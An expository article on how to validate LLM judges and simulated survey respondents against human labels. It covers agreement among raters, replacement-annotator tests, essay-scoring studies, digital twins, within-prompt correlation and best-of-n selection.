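Half of the 1,000 verdicts are passes in both cases, so the histograms are identical. A grader that reports a 50% chance of a pass for every answer is exactly right about the contested answers and useless for the clear ones. The overall variance is the sum of two parts:

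variance of all labels = average variance of the labels for one item + variance of the items' average labels

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the total variance is 0.25 in both cases. It comes entirely from raters disagreeing about the same item when the answers are contested, and entirely from differences between items when the answers are clear. We therefore can't tell how much raters disagree from the total variance alone.

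A developer could legitimately build a grader to predict the spread of opinions by estimating, for each answer, what share of people would pass it. If the estimates were right and someone shuffled them among the answers, their distribution would stay the same, but most of them would now be wrong. So even when people disagree, an evaluator still has to compare the grader with people item by item, using the distribution of opinions on each item as the target.

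How much people disagree depends on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses from language models, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, so disagreement among people can hardly excuse a judge that differs from them on that task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured an agreement of only 0.01, where 0 is chance, on which of two synthetic voices sounds better. At that level, a random number generator matches a person's choices about as well as another person does, and giving it the human label distribution would not make it a useful grader.

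Some reported reliability figures describe the average of a panel, which makes people look more unanimous than they are. If the intraclass correlation for single raters is 0.3, the average of twelve raters has a reliability of 0.84. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items from six benchmarks. Each panel's average was highly reliable, but the two panels agreed less well with each other. That agreement was highest on a 0 to 5 scale and lowest on a 0 to 10 scale. Pooling the benchmarks hid that the LLM judges agreed with each other much less on open-ended writing than on more objective tasks.

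### Human–human agreement as a benchmark

Researchers usually handle disagreement among raters by measuring how well the raters agree with each other and checking whether the grader agrees with them as well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this with five experts and three kinds of verdict. On whether a model had merely memorized a law, the grader's kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.77, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The grader's results for the other two verdicts were also within the human range.

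The benchmark can also rule out human disagreement as the explanation for low agreement between judges and people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three people and five LLM judges used three rubrics to score the same answers to questions about culture. For task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% of the level among people. For the two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66%, so the judges disagreed with people considerably more than people disagreed with each other.

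When people agree only weakly with each other, a grader can match their level of agreement and still make many errors. Suppose each person's score is the true score plus an independent error, and two people's scores have a correlation of 0.49. A grader that always gave the true score would have a correlation of √0.49 = 0.70 with each person. A grader that only reached the human level of 0.49 would have a correlation of just 0.70 with the true scores. Agreement between people is therefore not an upper limit on a grader's agreement with them, and a good grader should exceed it.

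A label that combines five experts' judgments contains less noise than one expert's label, so it is easier to agree with. When evaluators compare a judge's agreement with the agreement between pairs of experts, they should therefore use the judge's agreement with individual experts rather than with the combined label. In the study of scientific laws, the judge's kappas with individual experts were between 0.66 and 0.88.

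The benchmark also doesn't measure what kind of errors the grader makes. If one teacher overrates long essays and another underrates them, their errors partly cancel when both mark an exam. A grader with the same kappa as a typical teacher could overrate long essays for every student, and running it twice wouldn't correct this.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) screens LLM judges by their correlation with human scores, then compares their agreement with humans to human–human agreement. Three experts per item and 54 LLMs scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers first dropped the LLMs whose correlation with the average expert score was below 0.80, which left 36. They then compared each remaining LLM's average kappa with the experts to the kappas among the experts, which averaged 0.801.

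Of the 36 LLMs, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and four were above that range. The remaining nine had passed the correlation test, but their agreement was below the range. Han and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an invented judge that always scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

The cut-off for human-like agreement is rough because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts. Han and colleagues ask whether the four LLMs above the range are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying. A judge close to the experts' shared view would show higher agreement, so higher agreement isn't suspicious in itself.

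### Replacing one annotator with an LLM

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the human benchmark into a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people who label the same sample, often 50 to 100 items, and works like this:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how well that person and the LLM each agree with the remaining people.
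2. Compute the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human labels, and Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
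4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The study tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best. At least five of the six passed on each of three datasets, which covered restaurant reviews and climate news. None passed when comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries, although two passed on the summaries after seeing four examples with human ratings.

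Calderon and colleagues rank judges by a related score, the average share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as a person. The results on the summaries also show a weakness in this score. Mistral-7B had the highest score, 0.62, although its correlation with human ratings was only 0.12. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.54, but a score of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. When most summaries get similar ratings, a judge can stay close to the human ratings by giving the common ones, without recognizing which summaries are better.

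Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test gives each item the majority label or, on numerical scales, the average rating. Such a judge represents what people have in common and leaves out their disagreements. They also warn that researchers could make an LLM look good by choosing careless annotators, so they ask researchers to always report how well the annotators agree.

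*AltRA-Test* is a follow-up that works when different people have labeled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and compares agreement before and after using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works with any number of raters. The LLM passes if it is almost certain that the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.72, their disagreement is 0.28, so alpha must fall by less than 0.028.

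Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of judge and dataset with one standard prompt, using models including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge passed in 71, and in 49 of those, agreement was higher with the LLM's label than without it. But on a dataset about loneliness, human raters had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one in three of their labels with the best judge's lowered it to 0.61. Disagreement among the raters can't explain why none of the eleven judges passed on that dataset.

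One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, also has known correct labels. Nine combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as people on it, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the test, although recognizing objects in photographs is much less subjective than judging persuasiveness.

The test is unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. An LLM can also pass without representing everyone. A simulated LLM that followed the larger of two groups with different views passed easily, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed.

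### When one rater accepts several scores

A single rater can also be undecided. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which one rater considers more than one score reasonable, for example because the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. Most studies make raters choose one score, which hides whether they held a firm opinion or picked arbitrarily.

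Suppose 40% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 30% find both answers reasonable. If raters must pick one answer and the last group chooses at random, 55% will answer "toxic". For another comment, 55% think it is clearly toxic and 45% think it clearly isn't. Both comments get the same split of recorded answers, but 70% of raters would accept "toxic" for the first and only 55% for the second. A moderator who removes comments that at least 60% of people could reasonably find toxic would remove only the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices generally cannot reveal this difference unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when both answers seem reasonable.

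This can make evaluators choose the wrong judge. Across 11 rating tasks and eight LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that LLMs resolve undecided cases in very different ways. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers took undecided cases into account, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human decisions about 30% less well. They had no data on which scores the human raters would have accepted, so they tried a range of assumptions, and the ranking could be different with real answers.

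They recommend telling raters how to handle undecided cases, for instance with a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every score they find reasonable, and evaluators can compare the share of people who accept each score with the judge's share. If forced choices already exist, collecting both a forced choice and all reasonable scores for about 100 items worked almost as well in their experiments. Each comparison is between people and the judge on the same item.

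### Can judges predict where people disagree?

An LLM judge that always gives the majority view makes people look more united than they are. Omar and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version of their test, which an LLM fails if it raises agreement too much, as well as if it lowers agreement too much. This version is better suited to research on differences of opinion, but it checks only the overall amount of disagreement. An LLM could pass by disagreeing with people as often as a typical person does, even if its disagreements fall on items where people are unanimous.

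A direct test would use several human labels per item and check whether the judge is least certain about the items that divide people most. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) uses ratings of how difficult English sentences are for learners, and proposes a way to predict which of an LLM's ratings people are likely to dispute. The method represents the sentences with a small language model and doesn't need the LLM's own probabilities. Such predictions can help decide which items to send to people, as Texas did with low-confidence answers, but they concern disagreement between the LLM and people, not disagreement among people. The LLM can be wrong about an item on which all the human raters agree.

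## Studies in which averages matched and individual scores did not

In practice, learned graders rarely reproduce the whole distribution of human scores unless someone has rescaled their output. In most of the studies below, only the means matched and the LLM's scores varied less than people's, so comparing the spreads would have revealed part of the problem. Each study also has human scores for the same items, which show how large the individual errors were despite the matching means.

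All the LLMs in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree better with people. The studies still show how much error individual scores can have when the averages match.

### Essay marks where only the mean matched

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university. One academic had already marked each essay on seven criteria, and a weighted average of those marks gave the overall mark out of 100. Each model worked under four conditions: the rubric alone with one essay per chat, the rubric alone with all the essays in one chat, human marks as extra guidance, and human marks plus written feedback.

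The human marks averaged 66.1. GPT-4o, given only the rubric and one essay per chat, averaged 1.2 marks higher, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.239). The means for the other seven combinations of model and condition differed significantly from the human mean, ranging from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above it.

The overall means were close, but the means for individual criteria differed widely. The same version of GPT-4o gave 8 points less than people for presentation, on average. Its overall mean was still slightly above the human mean. Because the overall mark is a weighted average of the criteria, GPT-4o must have marked at least one other criterion higher than people did.

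Across all eight combinations, the difference between the model's overall mark and the human mark for a single essay ranged from −24 to +21. The largest difference in means was 7.3 marks, so differences in means account for only a small part of this range.

They also estimated how the models' marks changed with the human mark. For each extra human mark, the models gave only 0.038 more, whereas perfect agreement would give 1 more. The printed standard error (0.008) and t statistic (3.6) are inconsistent, since 0.038 divided by 0.008 is 4.75. But the predicted marks imply a similar slope. The models would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked 80.

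These predictions are almost the same as those of a grader that gives every essay 66. That grader would mark the weaker essay 16 marks too high, as the models do, and the stronger one 14 too low, compared with 13 for the models. The models' actual marks varied around the predictions, but little of that variation followed the human marks.

In every combination, including the one with the matching mean, the standard deviation of the overall marks was 1.5 to 4.5 points smaller than that of the human marks. Comparing the spreads would therefore have revealed a difference, but not how weakly the marks followed the human ones, because a good calibrated grader's marks also have a narrower spread than human marks.

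*Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (Lundgren, 2024) reported similar results earlier. GPT-4 graded 60 political science master's essays from the University of Gothenburg on a scale from 1 to 7, using four prompts. The last column of the table shows the error calculated from the published means, spreads and correlations, using the formula given earlier.

| Grader | Mean | Standard deviation | Same grade as the teacher | Kappa | Correlation | Mean squared error |
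|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.95 | 1.47 | | | | |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 5.60 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4, grading criteria | 5.03 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.16 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4, two reference papers | 5.30 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.08 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4, all of these plus an expected grade distribution | 5.17 | 0.81 | 27% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| Always 4.95 | 4.95 | 0 | | | undefined | 2.2 |

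Lundgren summarizes the results as mean scores close to the teachers', with 35% agreement and a kappa of 0.18. The agreement and kappa figures come from the basic prompt, the only one whose mean differed significantly from the teachers'. The three prompts with matching means had fewer exact matches and lower kappas. Choosing a prompt by its mean would have ruled out the one with the most exact matches, although that prompt also had the largest squared error.

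None of the prompts did much better than giving every essay the teachers' average. GPT-4 with the grading criteria had a correlation of 0.31 with the teachers' scores. A calibrated grader with that correlation should have a standard deviation of 0.31 times the teachers' 1.47, or 0.46, and GPT-4's was 0.45. Its narrow spread was therefore about right for a grader this weak. Stretching its scores to the teachers' spread would have raised the squared error from 2.0 to about 3.0.

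The last prompt told GPT-4 which grade distribution to expect. Of the four prompts, it produced the widest spread of grades, though only about half the teachers' spread, and the lowest correlation. The prompt with reference papers had the highest correlation, 0.43, but its rank correlation was only 0.10, so a few unusual essays may have produced much of the higher figure.

### Essay scores where the mean and spread both came close

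*Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (Tate et al., 2024) comes closer to a full match. Tate and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a secondary school teacher and score three sets of essays from 1 to 6. The prompt described a top essay but gave no examples. Trained raters had already scored the essays. The weighted kappas in the table use a slightly different weighting from the quadratic one.

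| Essays | Human mean (standard deviation) | GPT-3.5 mean (standard deviation) | Weighted kappa | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 493 on history | 3.16 (1.25) | 3.44 (1.27) | 0.52 | 76% |
| 344 on literature | 2.69 (0.85) | 2.71 (0.77) | 0.23 | 83% |
| 949 from a public collection | 3.38 (1.20) | 3.36 (0.94) | 0.52 | 89% |

The literature essays had the lowest agreement of the three, although the means differed by only 0.02 points and the standard deviations by 0.08. An evaluator who looked only at these differences would probably approve the grader. For the history essays, the means differed significantly, but the weighted kappa was more than twice as high as for the literature essays.

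If the correlation for the literature essays was about as low as the weighted kappa, GPT-3.5's mean squared error was around 1.0. Giving every essay the mean human score would have produced a lower error, 0.72.

GPT-3.5's scores for the literature essays matched the human scores in mean and nearly in spread, but not in overall distribution. GPT-3.5's scores peaked at 2, with almost none lower, whereas the human scores peaked around 3. A histogram would have shown this difference.

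According to the abstract, "substantial" agreement with humans is achievable. On the usual scale, that means a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80. The study's figure in that range, 0.79, measures agreement between two human raters of the history essays. Agreement between GPT-3.5 and humans was only fair to moderate.

Tate and colleagues reasonably argue that such a grader could still be useful for early drafts, where a student only needs a rough idea of the level. GPT-3.5 was within one point of the human score for 76% to 89% of essays. They add that this beats the 74% for two human raters, but the comparison is doubtful because the study that first collected the history essays reported 92%. Scoring within one point is also easy when most essays get middling scores. If the human scores for the literature essays were roughly normal, always giving a 3 would have been within one point about as often as GPT-3.5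 was.

The grader was also less accurate for students still learning English. In the public collection, people and GPT-3.5 again gave these students' essays close average scores, 2.82 and 2.90, but weighted kappa was 0.43 for them and 0.52 for the other students. When the researchers later pooled all three sets and tried GPT-4, weighted kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for the other students but only from 0.36 to 0.37 for English learners.

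### How well LLMs usually agree with essay raters

Some LLM essay graders agree closely with people. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies for which the paper reports it. Most studies had values above 0.30, but many values were below the 0.70 that testing organizations usually require. Correlations in another 22 studies ranged from 0.05 to 0.91.

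The synthesis gives no overall average for agreement because the studies reported their results too differently, with some giving only the best of many attempts. Agreement also varied widely within studies. In one, weighted kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the LLM, the prompt and the set of essays. A school therefore can't rely on a figure published for a different task. The synthesis covers agreement but not means or spreads, so it doesn't show how often a matching mean went with poor agreement.

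*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT and Llama models on over 5,000 essays without training them on the task. On two tasks from a set of American school essays, two human raters agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.72, while no model exceeded 0.30 with either rater. On essays by university students learning English, the best model reached 0.34. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

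Comparing distributions would have been worthwhile for one of the school tasks in this study, where Llama 3's scores had a weighted kappa of 0.30 but a correlation of 0.57 with the same rater.

Rescaling Llama 3's scores to the rater's mean and spread would raise its weighted kappa to the level of the correlation, about 0.57. The remaining gap to the 0.72 agreement between two human raters comes from scoring the wrong essays high or low, which rescaling can't fix.

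### Simulated survey respondents

A simulated respondent is an LLM that answers a survey in place of a real person described in its prompt. The mathematics is the same as for a learned grader, with people in place of items and each person's real answer in place of the human label.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues described each of 7,530 respondents from a large US election survey to ChatGPT 3.5 by age, race, income, party and other characteristics. ChatGPT then rated each person's feelings toward groups such as Muslims or conservatives, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The survey had the respondents' own ratings for 11 of these groups.

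ChatGPT put the groups in largely the same order as people did, and each of its 11 averages was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a loose standard, since the rule for essay-scoring engines allows a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations. ChatGPT's answers varied less than people's did, especially about racial and religious groups.

When Bisbee and colleagues split the respondents by party and race, the errors were larger, with some averages off by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. These errors partly cancelled in the overall average. For individual respondents, the average error was roughly 15 to 35 points, depending on the group being rated, the respondent's party and the prompt.

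The researchers also estimated how feelings depended on characteristics such as age or education, which political scientists usually want to know. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly between simulated and real answers, and 32% of those that differed had the opposite sign.

The narrow spread of the simulated answers could also lead researchers to survey too few people. For an 80% chance of detecting that hostility between the parties had changed since 2012, a researcher would calculate a sample size of 129 people from the real answers but only 16 from the simulated ones.

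A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on detailed information about one person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created twins by giving GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The participants and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

| Comparison | Result for the twins |
|---|---|
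| Mean | 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean on average, with a significant difference for 105 of 164 outcomes |
| Spread | Smaller than the human spread for 154 of 164 outcomes |
| Correlation across people | 0.20 on average |
| Accuracy for single answers | 0.748, compared with 0.734 for GPT-4.1 without any personal information |

The means matched only some of the time, so this study is only a partial example of matching averages. On a scale from 1 to 7, the twins' answers were off by about 1.5 points on average, and those of GPT-4.1 without personal information were off by about 1.6. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range. Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds.

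The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart than at predicting their exact answers. For a question about feeling a lack of control, adding the full personal information to basic demographics raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

### A more human spread with worse predictions

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed the twins' answers and three other data sets. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real and predicted answers, which leaves only how a person differs from other people. The predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these differences.

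The twins did capture a little real information about individual participants. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among participants 10,000 times, the share for the twins fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. But in all four data sets, predicting the average human answer for everybody was more accurate than using the LLM. That method needs other people's answers to the same question, which aren't always available.

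The highest share, 10.8%, came from a data set in which an LLM answered four questions from the US election survey. That share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. On the typical question, the LLM's answers had 99% of the spread of the human answers. When the spreads are equal, any correlation below 0.5 gives a larger squared error than always answering with the human average. The LLM's average absolute error was also larger than that method's.

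Ahn and colleagues also compared two LLMs before and after training on people's earlier survey answers. For one of them, GPT-4.1, the training raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. To see whether the predictions had also improved, the researchers measured how well the twins captured people's lasting views on particular questions, beyond a general tendency to answer high or low. For example, one person might like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro. These views made up an estimated 48% of the variation between people. GPT-4.1 captured 4.3 of those 48 percentage points before the training and 1.7 after.

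For the other model, GPT-4.1-mini, the figure fell from 5.7 points to 0.5 on a different set of questions. Neither model's average answers moved closer to the human averages. A developer who judged the training only by the spread would have called it a success.

Few researchers would have noticed that individual scores did not match, judging by the papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed. Of 52 studies that used simulated respondents, 35 compared only averages and 11 compared distributions. The other six compared predictions with each person's own answers, but none checked whether the LLM predicted those answers better than the average human answer did.

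### Which explanations the researchers tested

Noise in the human scores explains only part of the low agreement in the studies that could test for it. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that had asked the same people the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They estimated that 61% of the variation between people was stable. The LLM explained about 5%, so most of what it missed was not noise. In the essay studies with two human raters, the raters agreed with each other much better than the LLMs agreed with them.

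Kay and colleagues had one human mark per essay, so they could not test for noise in the human marks. Such noise flattens the relationship between human and model marks. If half of the variance in the human marks were noise, a grader that always gave the true mark would have a slope of only 0.5. But for such a grader to have a slope of 0.04, the human marks would have to be almost entirely noise.

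The models' marks varied little between runs. Each model marked 15 of the essays five times with the same prompt, and the overall marks for an essay typically had a standard deviation of only 1.5 to 2 points. Averaging several runs would therefore do little to reduce errors of 20 points.

Adding detail to the prompts brought no clear improvement in Lundgren's study. In Mathew and colleagues' study, adding example essays with human scores produced modest gains on some tasks and models but not on others.

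Part of the problem with the digital twins was that the personal information is a weak predictor of answers to the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same information plus up to 650 people's answers to the new question, and the correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29.

In all of these studies, the grader's errors canceled out, which follows from the averages matching. In the bioscience essays, the match seems partly due to luck. GPT-4o's marks were close together in every condition, but their mean varied. With only the rubric, the mean was about 67 when each essay had its own chat and 73 when all the essays were in one chat. Only the first was near the human mean.

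The LLM graders also tended to give central scores. The researchers measured this directly in nearly every case, except for GPT-3.5's history scores, but nobody tested the cause. Kay and colleagues suspect the cause is rubrics that separate the top marks only by words like "excellent" and "outstanding". Tate and colleagues wonder whether LLMs were trained on more average writing than very good or very bad writing.

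The last explanation, that LLMs rely on surface features such as spelling and style, has the weakest evidence. Lundgren inferred it because changing the prompt made little difference, but that could have other causes. Mathew and colleagues read essays on which the LLMs and people disagreed strongly, and found that the LLMs tended to overrate short, readable essays with thin arguments and to mark down well-developed ones for small language errors. This fits the explanation, but longer essays tend to have better arguments, so reading existing essays can't separate the effects of length and argument quality. A direct test would add spelling mistakes to some essays without changing the arguments, then have both people and the LLM score the two versions.

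## Ranking answers to the same prompt

An essay mark that is 20 points too high is wrong whatever marks the other essays got. But best-of-n selection depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 20 points to every score doesn't change which answer is selected.

The same is true of much reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common method called GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

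advantage = (answer's reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Rewards of 3, 4, 4 and 5 give advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and so do rewards of 13, 14, 14 and 15. If all the answers get the same reward, the advantages are usually set to zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such prompts "zero-variance prompts".

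*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, the upper limit on the training signal from a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards for its answers. If one of eight answers is right, the limit is about two-thirds of what it would be with four right.

A model can therefore predict success well and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same problem. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, before a given language model has written any answer, whether it will solve a problem. The predictions separated problems that the language model would solve from those it wouldn't, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.9. This helps with deciding how many answers to sample, which is one of the intended uses. But every answer to a problem gets the same prediction, so the predictions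 can't be used to rank them.

### Measures of ranking and their treatment of ties

Here is an invented prompt with four answers. The grader has given two of them the same top score.

| Answer | Human label | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 4 |
| X | 7 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 3 |

Four answers make six pairs. The grader orders four pairs correctly, gets Y and Z the wrong way round, and ties W with X.

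- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. It is 80% if the evaluator leaves out the tie, 75% if the tie counts as half right, and 67% if it counts as wrong.
- Kendall correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Here it is 3/6 = 0.50. A common version, tau-b, has a smaller denominator when there are ties and gives 0.55.
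- Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied answers share the average of their ranks, so W and X both have rank 1.5. The result is 0.74.
- Top-1 accuracy is how often the grader picks the best answer. With ties broken at random, it is 50% here.
- Recovery is the share of the possible gain from selection that the grader obtains. A random choice has an average label of 6 and the best answer has 9. The grader picks W or X, with an average of 8, so its recovery is (8 − 6) / (9 − 6) = 67%.

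Top-1 accuracy counts a slightly worse answer and a terrible one as the same error, whereas recovery depends on how much worse the chosen answer is than the best one. Recovery is therefore the most direct measure of how well selection finds good answers. It requires human labels for all the answers, on a scale where the size of a difference is meaningful, while pairwise accuracy only requires knowing which answer in each pair people prefer.

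Whether a grader looks good can depend on how the evaluator treats ties. If a grader gives both answers the same score in 90% of pairs and ranks 80% of the rest correctly, an evaluator who drops the ties will report 80% accuracy. In use, with ties broken at random, the grader would be right 53% of the time.

### Splitting the correlation

When evaluators pool the answers to many prompts and compute one correlation, they mix two abilities. One is knowing which prompts tend to get good answers, and the other is knowing which answer to a prompt is better. To separate them, an evaluator averages the scores for each prompt, subtracts that average from each score, and does the same with the human labels. The between-prompt correlation compares the averages, and the within-prompt correlation compares what is left after subtracting them. The overall correlation combines the two:

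ρ = ρ_between × √(b_G × b_H) + ρ_within × √(w_G × w_H)

Here b_G is the share of the variance in grader scores that lies between prompts, and w_G is the share within prompts. The corresponding shares for human labels are b_H and w_H.

Suppose 81% of the variance in human labels lies between prompts. Shuffling the labels among answers to the same prompt then produces a "grader" that ranks those answers at random, yet has the same label distribution as the humans, the same average for every prompt, and an expected correlation of 0.81 with the original labels.

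A reward model could also rank the answers to every prompt perfectly and still have an overall correlation close to zero. The preferences used to train it don't determine the constant added to all the scores for a given prompt, and these constants could differ greatly between prompts.

### A judge with a correlation of 0.47

The 81% figure comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which tested a judge's choices directly. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. Two answers came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores, which are only a stand-in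 for true quality.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with tied scores | 67% |
| Pairwise accuracy, leaving out ties | 67.6% |
| Pairwise accuracy, counting ties as half | 55.2% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Choosing at random would find the best of four answers about 25% of the time, so 31.6% is a small improvement. The 95% confidence interval for recovery is 18.9% to 23.3%, so having too few prompts doesn't explain the low recovery.

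Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula above, differences between prompts therefore contributed about 0.41 to the overall correlation, and differences within prompts only 0.06. With the same between-prompt contribution, a judge that was no help in choosing among answers to the same prompt could still have had an overall correlation of 0.41, while one that tracked the differences within prompts perfectly would have reached only 0.63.

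The judge could have given 101 different scores but used only about 20, which explains many of the ties. The reference scores tied in 16% of pairs, so they differed in most of the pairs that the judge tied. Landesberg also tested rounding the judge's scores to 20 levels, which changed the results very little. Because the judge already used about 20 levels, this test reveals little about the effect of coarse scores.

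Easy comparisons can make such a judge look much better. The data included a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Including these answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. A developer who wants to choose among several answers from one model should therefore test the grader on answers that are about as similar to one another.

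Recalibrating the scores didn't improve selection. Landesberg tested five judges on a sample of 500 prompts and adjusted each one's scores with a curve that never reverses their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points.

#### Asking the judge to compare two answers

In a separate test, Landesberg showed GPT-5 two answers at once and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 saw both answers together, it chose one in nearly all of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so the gain didn't come from guessing. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences between answers that it had given the same score.

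These results are for choosing between two answers, so the 61.2% isn't comparable with the 21.0% for choosing among four. The 7,000 pairs also include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, and the judge got almost all of those pairs right.

With four answers per prompt, the evidence for pairwise comparisons is mixed. On 3,741 of the prompts, combining whatever comparisons were available raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of these prompts had all six comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. Both samples are small, and the 40 prompts may not be typical, because GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was only 21.0% in the main test.

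### The expected gain from best-of-n selection

If scores and human labels for the answers to a prompt are jointly normal, a short calculation gives the gain from selection:

1. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's score is above the average score for its prompt.
2. Among answers with a given z, the average human label is the prompt's average label plus ρ_within × σ_within × z, where σ_within is the standard deviation of human labels among answers to one prompt.
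3. Best-of-n selection picks the answer with the highest z. On average, this z is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, written m_n here.
4. The chosen answer therefore has an average label above the prompt's average by:

expected gain = ρ_within × σ_within × m_n

The value of m_n is 0.56 for two answers, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. If human labels for answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the within-prompt correlation is 0.27, choosing the answer the grader scores highest gains 0.14 points with four answers and 0.24 with 16. With a perfect grader, the gains would be 0.51 and 0.88 points.

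The formula does not include the mean or spread of the grader's scores, so rescaling the scores to match the human mean and spread would not change the gain.

A perfect grader has a correlation of 1 and gains σ_within × m_n, so under these assumptions recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. For Landesberg's main test the prediction is 27%, against 21.0% in the data. Landesberg attributes the difference to ties and to departures from the normal model. The prediction was also fairly close for the five judges in the smaller sample:

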